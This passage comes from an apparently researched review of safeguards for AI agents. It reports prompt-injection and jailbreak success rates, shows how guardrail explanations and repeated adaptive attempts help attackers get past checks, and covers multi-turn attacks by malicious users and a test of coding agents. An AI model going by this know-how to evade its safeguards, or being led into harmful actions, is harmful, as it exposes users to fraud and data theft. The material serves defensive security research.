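| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained, explanation | 31.1% | 68.4% |

For the untrained guardrail, explanations did more harm than good. They allowed about 43 more successful attacks across the 474 scenarios and helped the agent complete only about 7 more tasks. This happened despite instructions not to reveal how the guardrail detects attacks or suggest a fix that an attacker could fake.

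Some of the increase may have causes other than leaked information. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are fixed and no attacker reads the guardrail's messages, explanations still raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%. Writing an explanation may have changed the guardrail's decisions, or the feedback may have led the agent to make more unsafe attempts. The rise was much larger on FORK-World (9 points compared with 1.5), which suggests that leaked information matters too.

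The trained guardrail largely avoided this problem. Man and colleagues trained it by repeatedly pitting it against an attacker on 65 pairs of harmless and harmful goals. After each round, a language model revised one side's written guidance based on what had worked and failed. The trained guardrail's messages focus on the user's task. In the rent example, the message says which payment is the rent and that the user asked to change only the amount. This gives the agent information it can use without giving the attacker a condition to fake.

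Training changed both the guardrail's decisions and its messages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. A second experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, tested that effect separately. With the trained decisions and a fixed message, the agent completed 60.1% of legitimate tasks and 22.6% of attacks succeeded. Adding the trained messages raised completion to 86.1%, while attack success stayed about the same at 22.1%.

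A good explanation therefore doesn't have to help the attacker. But this is one study with a single training run, and the attacker had not practised against the finished guardrail. More than a fifth of attacks still succeeded, so better messages didn't make this agent safe enough for tasks such as payments.

These results also raise doubts about earlier tests of feedback. With Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent, ToolSafe's TS-Guard reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 32.7% to 5.3%, but on FORK-World only from 95.0% to 54.6%. FORK-World's attacker has more access and more attempts. Nobody tested TS-Guard there with a fixed message in place of its explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed. Still, results against fixed attacks can greatly overestimate protection against an attacker who adapts.

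### Why repeated attempts matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 50, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 39%. A guardrail that stops 99% of attempts can therefore give weak protection against someone who keeps trying.

Learning from denials makes later attempts more likely to work, so the attempts are no longer independent. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each denial raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then about 83%, compared with 39% if the chance stayed at 1%.

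Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against one target in ten, and none succeed against the rest. A single attempt against a random target still succeeds 1% of the time, but if each target faces 50 attempts, at least one succeeds against only about 10% of targets.

Published results for two older models show this slower growth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that used strong prompt injections. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the success rate of a single attempt.

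| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Safeguards lowered the last observed figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards. Repeating an attack therefore matters much more in some settings than in others, and the success rate of a single attempt poorly predicts the result of a long attack.

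Attackers who adapt to refusals may need only a few attempts. AI4I (2026), an Italian AI research institute, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as chat models. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that changed in response to refusals, usually after one or two revisions. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. If agents behave similarly, a limit of three denials would come too late to stop many adaptive attacks, but it would still stop attackers who rely on many attempts in one session.

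### Agents facing malicious users

The original results in AgentHarm (2024) are for models that developers have since replaced, but researchers still use its malicious tasks. In TRIAD's tests, the four agents' harm scores without a guardrail ranged from 21.7 out of 100 for GPT-5.1 to 77.0 for Qwen3-32B. With Tri-Guard, they ranged from 9.9 to 15.4.

Most AgentHarm tasks begin with one explicit request, but a determined user can apply pressure over several turns. Man and colleagues tested three agents on benchmarks where the user is the attacker. MT-AgentRisk spreads a harmful task over several turns and follows a fixed script. STAC combines tool calls that look harmless on their own, and its attacker adapts in the final turns. In this part of FORK-World, the attacker adapts throughout. The table shows attack success rates without a guardrail and with the trained guardrail running on Claude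 Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent | Guardrail | MT-AgentRisk | STAC | FORK-World |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 85.6% | 81.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained | 10.9% | 11.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 63.5% | 93.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained | 9.6% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 62.8% | 96.7% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Trained | 6.8% | 12.6% | 34.6% |

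All three agents were easy to lead into harmful actions without a guardrail. The guardrail helped on every benchmark, but least on FORK-World. Adaptation may not be the only reason for the smaller benefit there, because the benchmarks also use different tasks and numbers of attempts.

There is less public evidence on the newest models as agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests. An expanded version of AI4I's study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and covers 7,826 harmful goals in chat. A panel of five judge models confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These counts suggest that a newer version isn't always harder to jailbreak, though they aren't rates for agents.

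### Whether refused users try again

The number of attempts also depends on how users react to a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs from 2023 to 2025 to compare what users did after a language model refused a prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical prompt in another conversation. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and user group, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

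After a refusal, 58% of follow-up messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated to manipulation, threats or other jailbreak tactics. After an answer, only 6.5% escalated. The refused and answered prompts weren't matched for similarity, so part of the difference may be that people who received refusals had riskier aims from the start. People who got what they wanted also had less reason to escalate.

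The study compares refusals with answers but doesn't separate out partial answers, and it may have labeled some of them as refusals. In one group of GPT-4o-mini conversations, a second classifier labeled 82% of the study's refusals as compliance, possibly because many offered some help. Zheng and colleagues tested partial answers separately but didn't track whether people tried again, so it remains unknown whether partial answers lead to fewer repeated attempts than refusals.

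Keeping more users in the conversation isn't necessarily safer. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Longer refusals help if they encourage people to accept an alternative, but do harm if they mainly keep people trying to get the original answer. We can't tell which is happening from the number of follow-up messages alone.

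### A test of guarded coding agents

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. In each scenario, a successful attack could have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft.

| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
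| :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

Successful attacks on Codex fell by about two-thirds when the automated reviewer was used. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing to improve. The Claude test is therefore weak evidence that auto mode's checks or its redirection after a denial stop prompt injections.

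We also learn less from ten runs of the same scenario than from ten different ones. No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but one could still work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

The comparison between companies has further limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the published comparison. The attacks could have been more effective against related Claude models as a result, or less effective if Anthropic had since fixed the same weaknesses. The browser tools came from Trajectory Labs and lacked the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

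A result against attacks developed for another model also does not show how well auto mode withstands an attack aimed at it. In August, Willison (2026) described an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger said worked against Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.
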